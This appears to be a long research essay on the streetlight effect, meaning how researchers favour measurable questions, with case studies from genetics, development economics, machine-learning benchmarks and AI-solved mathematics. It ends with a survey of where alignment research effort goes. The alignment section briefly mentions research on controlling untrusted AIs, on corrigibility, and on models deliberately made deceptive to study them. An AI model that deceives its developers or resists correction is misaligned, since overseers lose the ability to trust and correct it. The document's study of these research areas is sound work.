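Since around 2000, biologists have been able to run experiments on nearly every gene at once, so a gene that was awkward to study in 1985 may be easy now. Yet Stoeger and colleagues found that research attention was still divided among genes as unequally as it had been in 2000. They found that 27% of genes had never been the subject of a full paper, though data that could guide an experiment already existed for 83% of those. They estimated that studying every gene adequately would take at least five decades at the current pace.

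Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, found that large-scale experiments often identify little-studied genes, but authors rarely mention them in a title or abstract. These experiments return a list of "hits", meaning genes whose activity changed or that had a statistical link to some trait. In 148 studies of gene activity, 18,295 genes were hits at least once. The titles and abstracts mentioned 161 of them, which were much better studied than the rest.

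Those two numbers exaggerate the problem. A title has room for very few genes, and nearly every human gene is a hit in some study, so being a hit is poor evidence of importance. But authors were more likely to name a gene if many papers already covered it, or if they could order a ready-made DNA copy of it from a shared catalogue. Papers on less popular genes have tended to gather more citations since 2001, so authors had little to fear from choosing them, although popularity made no clear difference to citations in the large-scale studies themselves. Richardson and colleagues also report that 44% of the genes a US government programme had identified as promising targets for Alzheimer's disease had never appeared in the title or abstract of a paper on Alzheimer's.

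*COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* (2020) describes the same habit in research on a new disease. In the first months of the pandemic, researchers passed over genes that genome-wide data had flagged unless those genes were already well studied. It was too early to tell how important the ignored genes were.

For the second claim, this evidence is less simple than it first looks, because biologists mostly studied what had been convenient several decades earlier. When tools made other genes accessible, most researchers kept studying the same ones. Established alignment researchers may likewise be slow to take up work that AI has made faster. If so, the topics that are popular when AI labour becomes cheap could stay popular long after AI has made other topics just as easy. AI agents have no careers to protect, but the ones Anthropic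 assigned to sycophancy research also stayed very close to published methods.

Geneticists have a complete list of genes, so they can count the papers on each one and see which have been neglected. Some funders now pay for work on those genes. Alignment researchers can't check for gaps this way, because nobody has a list of all the questions that bear on whether advanced AI is safe.

### When a decent option stops the search

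Habit isn't the only reason researchers keep studying what they can already measure. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) show in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* that a group of perfectly rational people can do worse after learning something true and useful.

They tested this with a game in which five players face five mountains, each hiding a gem. Each gem has a 60% chance of being a topaz, a 20% chance of being a ruby and a 20% chance of being a diamond. Players take turns to choose a mountain and can see what the others chose, but not what they found. Once everyone has chosen, the players learn which gems were in the chosen mountains, and each earns the full value of the gem in their own, even if others chose the same mountain. Then they choose again, with the gems in the same places. In some rounds, the organisers reveal one mountain's gem at the start.

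In one version, a topaz was worth 1, a ruby 6 and a diamond 11. The average value of an unknown mountain is then:

0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 11 = 4

Suppose the organisers reveal a ruby. A player who explores instead of taking it gives up 2 on average in the first period. The player has a 20% chance of finding a diamond, which is worth 5 more than the ruby in the second period, so the average gain is 1. A player who considers only their own payoff therefore does better to take the ruby. But if one player finds a diamond, all five can choose it in the second period, so the group's average gain is 5, which is more than the 2 the explorer gives up.

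If all five take the ruby twice, each earns 12. If the organisers had revealed nothing, every mountain would have looked the same, so players would have lost nothing by spreading out, and each would have earned about 13 on average. Revealing the ruby does harm only when the chance of finding a diamond is within a certain range. If diamonds were much more common, players would look for them out of self-interest, and if they were much rarer, the whole group would be right to settle for the ruby.

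Hoelzemann and colleagues ran 720 rounds of the game with 180 people in Vienna. Revealing a ruby lowered a group's earnings by 5% compared with revealing nothing. In rounds with a diamond, it lowered the chance of finding the diamond by 56%. Revealing a topaz made no significant difference, and revealing a diamond helped a lot. The model predicted that nobody would explore after seeing a ruby, but some players did.

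The loss of earnings was small because a ruby is a decent prize. Whether alignment resembles the 5% or the 56% depends on how much a decent answer is worth. A method that halves deception in today's models has some value whatever happens later. But if safety depends on one neglected question, the field could produce many decent answers and still fail.

Competition weakened the effect. When only the first three players to reach a mountain could earn anything from it, revealing a ruby no longer reduced earnings, though groups still seemed to find fewer diamonds. When only one player could profit from each mountain, the effect disappeared. Science is usually closer to the original game, because a scientist loses little by joining a crowd. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite an estimate that follow-up projects get about 79% as many citations as similar projects that came first.

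AI could change this. If agents can exhaust a benchmark in two days, a human researcher may get almost no credit for the next small improvement on it, and exploratory work would become more attractive by comparison. This is speculative and depends on funders noticing how easy the results have become, but it is a reason to doubt that easy results will always attract more people.

The same paper looks for the effect in research on the genetic causes of disease. Tangier disease causes extremely low levels of "good" cholesterol. In 1982, a study found a moderate link to a gene called APOA1, and researchers concentrated on it. The real cause is a different gene, ABCA1, which nobody identified until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, an inherited bowel condition, found only weak leads. Researchers searched more widely and found the responsible gene by 1991. The two diseases received a similar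 number of papers.

To see whether this was typical, the economists used a database of research from 1980 to 2019 that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease. They compared 5,519 diseases by the best lead researchers had found by 2000. Diseases with a medium lead were less likely to have a breakthrough afterwards than diseases with only weak leads. The difference is 16 percentage points in the paper's abstract but 11 in its detailed results. Breakthroughs also came later, by 2.8 years according to the introduction and 1.7 years according to the detailed results. As in the game, the effect was strongest for diseases that few scientists were working on, and it disappeared for diseases with many.

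Diseases with a medium lead might differ from the others in ways that also make breakthroughs rare. To account for this, the economists used the fact that scientists tend to study a human gene sooner if mice have a matching one, because the experiments are cheaper. For some diseases, more of the genes with a match in mice happen to be medium leads. The share was 7 out of 27 for Tangier disease and 2 out of 23 for Gardner syndrome. Diseases with a higher share had fewer breakthroughs and longer delays.

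This evidence isn't quite as strong as a randomized experiment would provide, because a disease with many middling genes may have fewer excellent ones to find. The delay remained, though, when the economists looked only at diseases that eventually had a breakthrough. The scores are also imperfect because they depend partly on how many sources support a link, and a link that gets more attention can gain more sources.

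The problem is probably worse in alignment than in the game. When someone explores a mountain in the game, everyone learns what is there. An alignment researcher who has the right answer to a hard-to-check question may be unable to prove it, so others may not follow and the researcher may get no credit. In the example above, that would shrink the explorer's average gain of 1 towards zero.

### "Hard" work in economics

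Economists have argued for years about whether their field has this problem. In *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* (2020), the Nobel laureate George Akerlof argues that the profession rewards "hard" work, meaning precise and rigorous as in "hard science", and penalises "soft" work. As a result, he argues, economists ignore important topics that they can't easily approach in a hard way.

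A made-up example shows how small a bias can have this effect. Suppose a journal must choose between two papers. One scores 9 for rigour and 4 for importance, and the other scores 5 for rigour and 9 for importance. With equal weights, the second paper wins by 7 to 6.5. If the editors give rigour 60% of the weight, the first wins by 7 to 6.6. Young economists who see this happen a few times will stop writing papers like the second one, so editors will no longer receive any to reject. Akerlof's remedies therefore include changing how economists publish and win promotion, as well as more tolerance for other kinds of work.

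The size of the problem is hard to measure because nobody can count the papers that economists never wrote. Akerlof's argument deserves weight because he is an experienced insider, but an insider with different tastes might list different omissions.

Randomised trials spread quickly in development economics after 2000. In a trial, researchers use a lottery to decide who gets a programme, such as free school meals, and later compare those who got it with those who didn't. Critics nicknamed the method's enthusiasts "randomistas". One critic, Martin Ravallion, argues in *Should the Randomistas (Continue to) Rule?* (2020) that insisting on trials "generates selection bias in what gets evaluated". For example, a government can't assign trade policy by lottery as it can mosquito nets. He adds that for a given budget, even a biased study without a lottery can come closer to the truth than an expensive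 trial.

Defenders of randomized trials have answered partly by counting papers. *Have RCTs taken over development economics?*, by World Bank economist David McKenzie, reports that the top five economics journals published 21 articles on development in 2000, none of which was a trial, and 32 in 2015, of which 10 were trials. Trials accounted for nearly all the growth, but they didn't push other work out of these journals, since the number of articles using other methods went from 21 to 22.

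McKenzie also looked beyond the most prestigious journals. Of the 454 development papers published across 14 journals in 2015, only 44 were randomised trials. Critics had accused younger researchers of refusing to study anything they couldn't randomise, so he checked the records of 53 of them. Trials made up 13% of the typical researcher's papers.

In *What does the development economics literature study the most?*, a more recent count, Leight used AI tools to classify 1,600 development papers from 2021 to 2025 and found that a quarter were trials. Firms were the most common topic, although critics had expected trials to draw researchers to health and education. Trade and macroeconomics, which trials had supposedly displaced the most, made up 15% of the development papers in the top five journals. The true share may be higher, because her method could miss macroeconomic papers and left out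 the specialist journals that publish many of them. The share of trials in the *Journal of Development Economics* roughly doubled between 2015 and the later period, from 13% to 25%, but in three of the general journals it fell from 44% to 28%.

The other defence is that answering a small question can have large effects. Ogden (2020), in *RCTs in Development Economics, Their Critics and Their Evolution*, gives the example of Pascaline Dupas, an economist who had helped set up a charity that gave away mosquito nets. Critics told the charity that people don't value what they get for free. Economists had argued about this for years without settling it, so Dupas ran a trial that varied the price. The trial was very influential, and the debate has largely disappeared. By one estimate, mosquito nets have prevented 450 million cases of malaria and 4 million deaths.

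Most of those lives would be credited to the nets, whatever the trial had found. Ogden acknowledges that the story is an anecdote, and he chairs GiveWell, a charity evaluator that relied on the trial when it directed $100 million to free nets. But the story shows that a narrow, measurable question can be important. It would have been a mistake to dismiss the trial because it couldn't explain why some countries are poor.

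Even some critics accept that the researchers use a wider range of methods than their reputation suggests. Angus Deaton, another Nobel laureate, writes in The India Forum's *Randomization in the Tropics Revisited* that J-PAL, the best-known research network for trials, was mistaken to use no other method, but that its members use many others in their own work.

The counts refute the claim that trials have taken over development economics. They don't refute Ravallion's narrower point about which government programmes get a careful evaluation, because a paper on firms or trade may not evaluate a programme at all. They also can't reveal Akerlof's missing papers. Still, they are the clearest evidence here against the second claim, because most researchers went on asking other questions even after a method that made some questions much easier to answer became prestigious.

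Alignment research may be less protected from the streetlight risk than development economics was. Before trials became common, development economics was already a large field with well-established methods for studying trade and growth, and journals that published the results. A trial also usually measures something people care about directly, such as whether children get malaria, whereas a deception benchmark measures only a stand-in for deception.

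### Shared benchmarks in machine learning

Machine learning research followed measurement much more completely, and the field benefited greatly. In *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), the statistician David Donoho calls the method behind this the field's "secret sauce". Following the linguist Mark Liberman, he names it the Common Task Framework. It needs public training data, competitors trying to build the best system for the same task, and a referee who automatically scores their systems on test data that none of them can see.

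In the 1960s, the US government asked J. R. Pierce, an engineer at Bell Labs, to review the machine translation research it was funding. Pierce thought that researchers had fallen for impressive theories of language instead of checking whether their systems could translate. He called the field prone to "glamor and deceit", and the funding almost disappeared for decades.

The field recovered by making its results checkable. IBM researchers obtained Canadian government documents in both English and French, which gave them a large set of examples to learn from. By the late 1980s, DARPA, the US military's research agency, had adopted shared tasks for translation research. A government standards institute kept the test data secret and scored the results. DARPA later used the same approach for fingerprints, speaker identification and many other problems.

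Liberman found that error rates on such tasks typically fell by a fixed percentage each year until they approached a limit set by the task and the data. Most of the progress came from many small improvements. If a system makes errors on 40% of its attempts and researchers cut that rate by a tenth each year, the rate will fall to about 5% after 20 years, even without a major new idea.

Donoho says the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that applied this framework systematically. This could partly be a selection effect, since people can only set up a shared task where they already know how to score an answer. Machine translation is better evidence because the same problem went from stagnation to steady progress once researchers had a common test.

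This approach neglected explanation, since a system could win without helping anyone understand language. Some eminent statisticians disliked that. When Leo Breiman urged statisticians in 2001 to pay more attention to prediction, David Cox replied that predictive success shouldn't be the main reason for choosing a model. As error rates fell, people got the usable translations they wanted but learned little about how people understand a sentence.

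Even a well-run contest can miss its purpose. Netflix paid a team $1 million for a better way to predict which films its customers would like, but Donoho mentions in a footnote that the company never used the winning algorithm.

### Close measures and cheap failures

Translation benchmarks worked mainly because they measured something close to the goal. A system that scores well on thousands of unseen sentences has done the job people want done, so it is nearly ready for use. Secret test data also made it hard to raise a score without improving the system. In genetics, by contrast, the amount of protein in a cell is a much weaker indicator of whether a gene could help cure a disease.

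Failure also did little harm. Competitors could submit many bad translation systems and lose only time, and a faulty one that reached the public would mostly cause embarrassment and inconvenience. Researchers could therefore find out where the benchmark was misleading and improve it.

That kind of correction works only if people can see the failures. Someone who reads a bad translation can usually tell, and may complain. Nobody complains about an unstudied gene, because patients don't know which drug they are missing. Similarly, players who settle for rubies never learn where the diamond was. This may be why attention to genes stayed so uneven for decades even though biologists knew about the problem, while machine learning researchers could keep replacing benchmarks that were no longer useful.

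Some alignment work is fairly similar to translation. If a model reveals private information, a person can see the leak in the transcript, and developers can usually fix the next version. A shared benchmark with secret test cases should speed up that work with little danger. It would be much less useful for finding out whether a model more capable than its testers will stay honest, because failures may go unseen and do serious harm.

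## How AI has changed the choice of topics in science and mathematics

In genetics, economics and machine learning, new tools and methods made some questions easier to answer, but people still did the research. AI now does part of the research, so it could change what people study more than those tools did. The largest study of AI's effect on the choice of topics covers the natural sciences.

### Papers that used AI

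*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compares papers that used AI with papers that didn't. The version that *Nature* accepted covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It leaves out mathematics and computer science, where many papers develop AI methods instead of applying them.

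The researchers trained a language model to recognise AI-assisted papers from their titles and abstracts, then compared its answers with the judgements of 12 experts on a sample of papers. The model's F1-score, which combines the share of its picks that were right with the share of AI-assisted papers it found, was 0.875 out of 1. It identified about 311,000 AI-assisted papers, or 0.75% of the total.

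To measure breadth, the researchers used another model to turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together. They drew random batches of AI papers and of other papers and measured the diameter of the region each batch covered. The typical diameter was 4.63% smaller for the AI papers, which covered a narrower range of topics in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields.

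This doesn't mean that science as a whole covers 4.63% less ground. Fewer than 1% of papers used AI, and extra papers on popular topics don't remove papers on other topics. Science narrows only if researchers give up other work to write the AI papers, and comparing batches of papers can't show whether they do.

Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same earlier work cited one another 22% less often when that work was an AI paper. They interpret this as a sign of "lonely crowds", in which many people work on the same popular topic without building on each other's results. But they also found that the papers citing an AI paper covered a 3.46% wider range of topics than those citing other papers. This suggests that some of them may not cite each other because their subjects are unrelated. A geologist and a cancer researcher who use the same image-recognition method, for example,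 have little reason to cite each other.

The gains to individual careers were much larger than the narrowing of topics. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received almost five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became research leaders 1.37 years earlier. If AI caused even part of these gains, scientists have a strong personal reason to choose questions it can help with, even when their field would gain more from other questions.

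It is hard to tell how much of this advantage AI causes. Ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories may take up new tools sooner, and a scientist who writes more papers has more chances to be counted as an AI user. Suppose AI papers were distributed among scientists at random, at the overall rate of 0.75% of papers. Someone with 50 papers would have a 31% chance of having at least one AI paper, compared with 4% for someone with 5 papers. AI users would then look far more productive even if AI did nothing for them. The advantage persisted when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

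It is also hard to tell whether AI caused the narrowing of topics, because topics with a lot of data attract AI and might have attracted crowds anyway. Of the explanations that Hao and colleagues tested, only the availability of data seemed to matter. They found almost no relation between a topic's funding priority or earlier impact and how much AI its researchers used. They warn that faster work "under the lamp post" of data-rich topics draws science away from questions about origins, for which data are scarce.

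Most of the period also came before research agents, as ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022. The results since then point the same way, but the researchers call them preliminary. The most common methods in these papers include statistical tools for sorting data and neural networks for recognising images. An image-recognition network needs a large set of images, so researchers could use it only where such data existed. An agent that reads papers, writes code and drafts arguments is less restricted by the available data. This method may also fail to detect the use of agents, since few abstracts mention that an AI wrote the analysis code.

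### Ideas from research agents

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, May 2026) tested the agents directly. Each run began with five related papers from one research area, and the agents could usually search for more papers published before the same cutoff date. They were instructed to produce novel ideas. Five agent designs and five language models produced 219,655 usable ideas in 155 areas of science.

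The AI ideas resembled one another more than human papers did. The average distance between two AI ideas in the same area was 0.554, which is 7.5% lower than the 0.599 between two of the human papers used as starting points. The AI ideas were also closer to their starting papers, at an average distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of those starting papers. The AI ideas covered 28.5% of the following year's most common research keywords, while the later human papers covered 36.5%.

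Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of comparison. An idea that combines five papers tends to land somewhere between them, so a collection of such ideas would be less spread out than the papers, whether a person or an AI combined them. A human paper can also cite one of the five in passing while studying something quite different, which makes human follow-up work look more adventurous than it is.

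Four of the five models were small, but that doesn't seem to explain the result, because GPT-5.4, by far the most capable of the five, fell furthest short of the human papers on both kinds of distance. One of the agent designs, Agent Laboratory, called for ideas "unlike anything seen before". This moved its ideas 0.382 from their starting papers, almost as far as human work, but they were also more alike than the ideas from any other design.

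Other researchers report similar convergence. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses in two natural sciences, and the answers clustered together. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, cite a US analysis in which grant proposals written with AI were closer to ideas that had already won funding. If thousands of scientists take suggestions from the same few models, a small bias in those suggestions could lead many of them to the same topics, even if each scientist finds the suggestion new.

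Bisht and colleagues also argue that AI distorts the choice of problem before any agent starts work. They call this the McNamara fallacy, after the US defence secretary known for managing the Vietnam War by numbers. In this fallacy, people measure what is easy to measure, ignore the rest, assume it doesn't matter, and end up denying that it exists. They argue that AI encourages this because developers need a number to optimise.

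Their example is the search for solid materials to replace the liquid in batteries. A model can generate candidates that conduct ions well. The real obstacle may be manufacturing the material cheaply or recycling it, but somebody has to notice that and decide what the model should optimise. The authors think scientists now mostly start from the tool and look for problems that suit it.

Their main evidence for this is the study by Hao and colleagues, so the two papers don't support the claim independently. The argument also applies better to training an AI than to using one. A company needs a score to train a model, but a scientist can ask the finished model about a question that has no score. The scientist is drawn towards measurable questions because the model is better at them.

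In *Math 2.0*, a set of lecture slides from October, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains that AI companies gave priority to solving mathematical problems because people agree on whether a proof is correct and software can check it, finding a proof takes no laboratory, and there is a large, high-quality literature to learn from. The companies therefore chose what to make AI good at partly by how easily they could check its work.

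### Mathematics in 2026

A computer can check whether a proof is correct but not whether the theorem was worth proving. Even Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, which describes a benchmark of unsolved problems, relies on mathematicians' opinions to rate each problem's significance. Mathematics therefore shows what happens when AI becomes extremely good at the parts of a subject that can be checked.

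*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. AI systems and mathematicians resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. On 20 November, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models resolved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that was arguably the most famous open problem.

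Techno | Phil | oSoph's *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026) reports that AI took part in settling 88 of the 95 problems from the top 300 that were settled in 2026. It also identifies djbinder as Damon Binder, who researches AI risk at Coefficient Giving. If at least 32 of the 95 were in the top 100, at most 63 were among the other 200, or about 32% of them. The most-discussed problems were therefore settled at a rate at least as high as the others, although there had presumably been more failed attempts to solve them.

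djbinder found no support for the idea that AI succeeds mainly by finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. One might have expected AI to favor them because a single shape can refute a claim about all shapes of some kind, and a machine can search through a great many. Counterexamples are also the easiest results to check, and they often teach less than a general proof.

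A separate set of results has almost the same proportion of counterexamples. On 6 October, OpenAI released solutions or partial solutions to 372 of about 4,000 open problems that it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 78 of them, or 21%, as counterexamples. The solved problems include 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models ranked as most important. If OpenAI tried all 500, the model succeeded on 18% of them and about 8% of the rest; if it tried fewer, the gap is wider. The model was therefore not solving only minor problems, unless the ranking favoured problems that are easy for models.

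### Solving a problem and understanding it

Many mathematicians were still dismayed. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on 11 September, contains a declaration signed by Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. The signatories accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could "destroy fertile ground".

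According to the declaration, solving a famous problem used to be a reliable proxy for new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the proof until a student could learn it from a textbook. AI companies now often rush to announce a solution before anyone has separated the new ideas from the rest of the argument.

Tao (2026) had given a psychological version of this argument the day before. Mathematicians have long told their funders that they aim to solve hard problems, and have played down how much time they spend on whimsical exploration. He calls this a "polite fiction", which did no harm while exploration was also the only way to reach a solution. An AI directed at the official goal can skip the exploration, and then nobody gains the lessons, collaborations and new questions that used to come from it. This is Goodhart's law again, though unusually, nobody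 is cheating. The proofs are correct, but solving a problem no longer guarantees those other benefits.

Tao also worries about how mathematicians will find their next problems. In another September post, Tao (2026) wrote that AI has "flattened the difficulty landscape" in many areas. Mathematicians used to learn a lot from which problems were difficult. If known methods settle nine questions and fail on the tenth, the tenth probably needs a new idea. When AI solves all ten, mathematicians lose that signal. The boundary between what AI can and can't do still exists, but it moves quickly, and Tao complains that companies don't disclose their models' failures. The roughly 3,600 problems that OpenAI's model didn't solve are potentially as useful a guide as the 372 it did.

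Tao concludes that promising problems are now the scarce resource. Even a rumour that somebody is working on one can set off a rush to solve it with AI, so mathematicians have a reason to keep good questions to themselves. In a passage quoted in Willison (2026), he compares this to mining a non-renewable deposit.

The mathematician Henry Cohn argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that people can't just request the answers they need from mathematicians or machines, because without understanding they can't work out what they need to know. On this view, if a field's researchers collect answers without understanding them, they gradually get worse at asking questions.

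The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, but Tim Gowers, another Fields medallist, explained publicly why he hadn't signed. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that what counts as understanding has always changed. He expects people to interpret AI's proofs together, as they already do with very long human ones. Nguyen's employer builds such systems, but he has a real precedent in the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem about symmetry whose proof took decades and fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb.

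### Wider reach or a stronger pull towards crisp problems

AI has widened what mathematics can reach. Some of the October solutions contained ideas that experts admired. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes finding a favourite technique of his in OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Using a method in distant areas spreads research out instead of crowding it around a popular topic. Mathematics was also the only one of the 12 fields in Tang and Yang's study where AI's ideas weren't more alike than the human papers. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson is confident that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 papers could do many new things with them, though this depends on somebody taking the time to understand them.

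But each of these successes began with a question that someone had already stated precisely. The early ones came disproportionately from the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left behind hundreds of short, self-contained questions. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported in August that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from these problems. They were convenient partly because the mathematician Thomas Bloom had put them on a website and worked out the most sensible version of the ambiguous ones (Quanta Magazine, 2026). AI's successes depended on Bloom's editing, which is the kind of work that is hard to check.

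Counts of solved problems can't show how much the choice of topics has changed. A question gets onto a list of much-discussed problems only after someone has stated it clearly and usually named it. A vague suspicion that two areas of mathematics are connected will never appear on such a list, so the list would look equally impressive whether mathematicians were pursuing these suspicions or had abandoned them.

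Computer security has a similar problem, but researchers can measure importance better there than in mathematics, because attackers reveal which flaws matter by using them. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that the number of known software flaws has grown much faster than the number that attackers are known to have used. More severe flaws have increased too, but generally less than minor ones. Attackers' habits and quick repairs could explain some of this. Still, it suggests that where people can grade discoveries by importance, counting them tends to overstate progress.

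The evidence that AI has redirected effort is therefore strongest for the AI companies, which chose mathematics in part because they could check the answers. The evidence is weak for mathematicians, since the results are only months old. Mathematicians might even move the other way, toward posing new problems, if well-stated ones run short and new ones become more valuable, much as judgement can become more valuable when experiments are easy to run. When Bloom built his list, he similarly hoped that modern methods would clear away the obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems" that would show the limits of current knowledge.

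### What carries over to alignment

The medallists' point about proxies applies to alignment almost unchanged. A researcher used to need some idea of what caused a model's sycophancy in order to reduce it, so a lower sycophancy score was also a sign that somebody understood the failure. Agents that try about 150 training methods and keep the best one can lower the score without anyone learning why it fell. The improvement is real, but it is weaker evidence of how the model will behave in a new situation, which an explanation would have helped predict.

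Tao's complaint about undisclosed failures also applies to alignment research. AI companies are the first to learn which alignment problems their agents can't solve. Publishing the failed attempts would help other researchers find the hard problems, and would do the companies little harm beyond some embarrassment.

In mathematics, AI could target well-defined problems and still work on important ones, because mathematicians had spent more than a century writing down precise questions that they agreed were worth answering. Alignment researchers have no comparable collection of questions, so an AI company that follows the same strategy in alignment will mostly find benchmarks to work on.

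Mathematicians can also leave a question alone for years without much harm, because a theorem stays proved and an unsolved problem will be just as interesting in twenty years. In alignment, a training method that makes this year's model honest may not work on the next one, and people need to know how to judge a superhuman system before they build it. If AI draws mathematicians away from the deepest questions for a decade, the answers come a decade later. The same delay in alignment research could mean that superhuman systems are built before its deepest questions are answered.

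## Where alignment effort goes now

The best counts of papers, staff and money in alignment research stop in or before November 2025. The founders of Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment theory announced in June 2026, say rapid improvement in coding agents since late 2025 made automated experiments feasible. The counts therefore mostly describe alignment research as it was before AI labour became cheap.

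### What researchers publish

The broadest count is Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. Its compilers went through papers, forum posts and a year of Twitter, and sorted about 700 items from the year to 30 November 2025 into research agendas. They spent about two hours on each entry. Adding up their lists gives this division:

| Branch | Listed outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
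| Training, studying and controlling current models | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability (looking inside models) | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Systems of many agents, and whose values to follow | 62 | 8% |
| Other | 38 | 5% |

The total is 772 because an item can appear under more than one agenda. The first three branches, where researchers mostly run experiments on existing models, make up 79% of the total. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised agents, has 10 listed outputs, or about 1%.

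Theory is only a rough stand-in for hard-to-check work. Some theory consists of theorems, which a proof checker can confirm, and some experiments on current models raise questions that people can settle only by argument. Arb Research also warns that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning things one can already write a paper about, so the table leaves out unfinished lines of thought.

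Counting published outputs also understates how much effort goes into checkable work. The review lists 18 outputs for what it calls iterative alignment, in which companies adjust a model by optimising what it produces. It guesses that more than 500 people do this work, mostly on the teams that train models after the initial stage. Iterative alignment has less than twice as many outputs as agent foundations, but probably dozens of times as many people.

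The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* also records which recognised problems each agenda would help with if it succeeded. Its website lists 24 agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values, but only 6 that address corrigibility, which means getting a capable system to accept shutdown or correction. These counts don't show how many people work on each problem, because an agenda can involve one researcher or a hundred.

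For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams read the titles and abstracts of 80 safety papers from three leading companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published between January 2022 and July 2024. They put each paper in the category that fitted best. Better use of human feedback accounted for 39% of the papers, interpretability for 24%, robustness for 13% and safety evaluations for 11%. Only two papers were about systems that are safe by design, such as those with proofs of how they will behave. There was no category for agent foundations.

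The three companies had published nothing on controlling untrusted AIs, which means getting useful work out of a model that may be working against its developers. A year later, Arb Research listed 22 outputs on control, but it counted the whole field. That may explain much of the difference, so the two counts don't show that control research grew.

Delaney and colleagues also predicted which neglected topics companies would have little reason to take up. One was "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise badly behaved to study them. But by late 2025 this was a busy area. Arb Research lists 17 outputs just on emergent misalignment, where training a model on one narrow bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Researchers can evidently crowd into a new topic within a year with little help from AI agents, so it will be hard to attribute the next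 such rush to AI.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) tracked company research over time. They used a language model to pick out 1,178 safety and reliability papers from 9,439 papers on generative AI, written at five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They divided credit for each paper by the number of its authors at each institution. Company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while attention to bias declined. Only 4% of the company papers dealt with high-stakes matters in deployed systems, such as persuasion, misinformation and medical use, compared with 6% of the university papers.

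This looks like a streetlight effect, since a company can test a model in the laboratory much more easily than it can trace the model's effects on millions of users. But Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, because evidence of harm from a product can hurt sales or invite regulation. Their split between work before and after release also differs from the distinction that matters here, since a proof about debate and a deception benchmark would both count as work before release.

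### The withdrawal from agent foundations

The clearest case of an organisation leaving hard-to-check work came before AI agents could do much research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made agent foundations its focus in 2013. Researchers in this field study, for example, how an ideal agent should make decisions, or how it could modify itself without losing its goals. People can check a proof about such an agent, but they have to argue about whether the agent resembles any system that companies will build.

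In 2017 MIRI shifted its main effort to more engineering-heavy research, and by the end of 2020 its leaders thought that push had "largely failed". In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in its strategy update that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI thought it very unlikely that alignment researchers would make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some staff more than they expected, and the public and policymakers had been unexpectedly receptive to warnings. One colleague disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength over the medium to long term.

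MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team in June 2024. According to MIRI (2024), Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had become "increasingly pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results" in the time available. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding. In August, the researcher Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of work for over a month and hadn't yet secured a grant.

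MIRI's path resembles that of Alice in Wentworth's story, who gives up on a hard problem and moves into governance. But MIRI's leaders also thought that AI progress had left them less time, and this led them to leave agent foundations. Anyone who finds that theoretical work has declined since 2025 will have to separate the effect of this time pressure from the appeal of easy experiments, because both have been growing at once.

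Shorter deadlines don't necessarily count against such work. One person who advised the departing team at first opposed the split because he thought agent foundations should be ready for a period when AI can help with the research. He came to think the team would be better off in an organisation that believed in it.

### Fewer people or a smaller share

Headcounts allow a rough comparison over time. In 2022, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* put the number of full-time technical staff at about 300. A revised list from September 2025 has about 600, across some 70 organisations. In that list, the number of people at organisations devoted to agent foundations fell from 18 in 2023 to 8 in 2025, or from about 3% of technical staff to about 1%.

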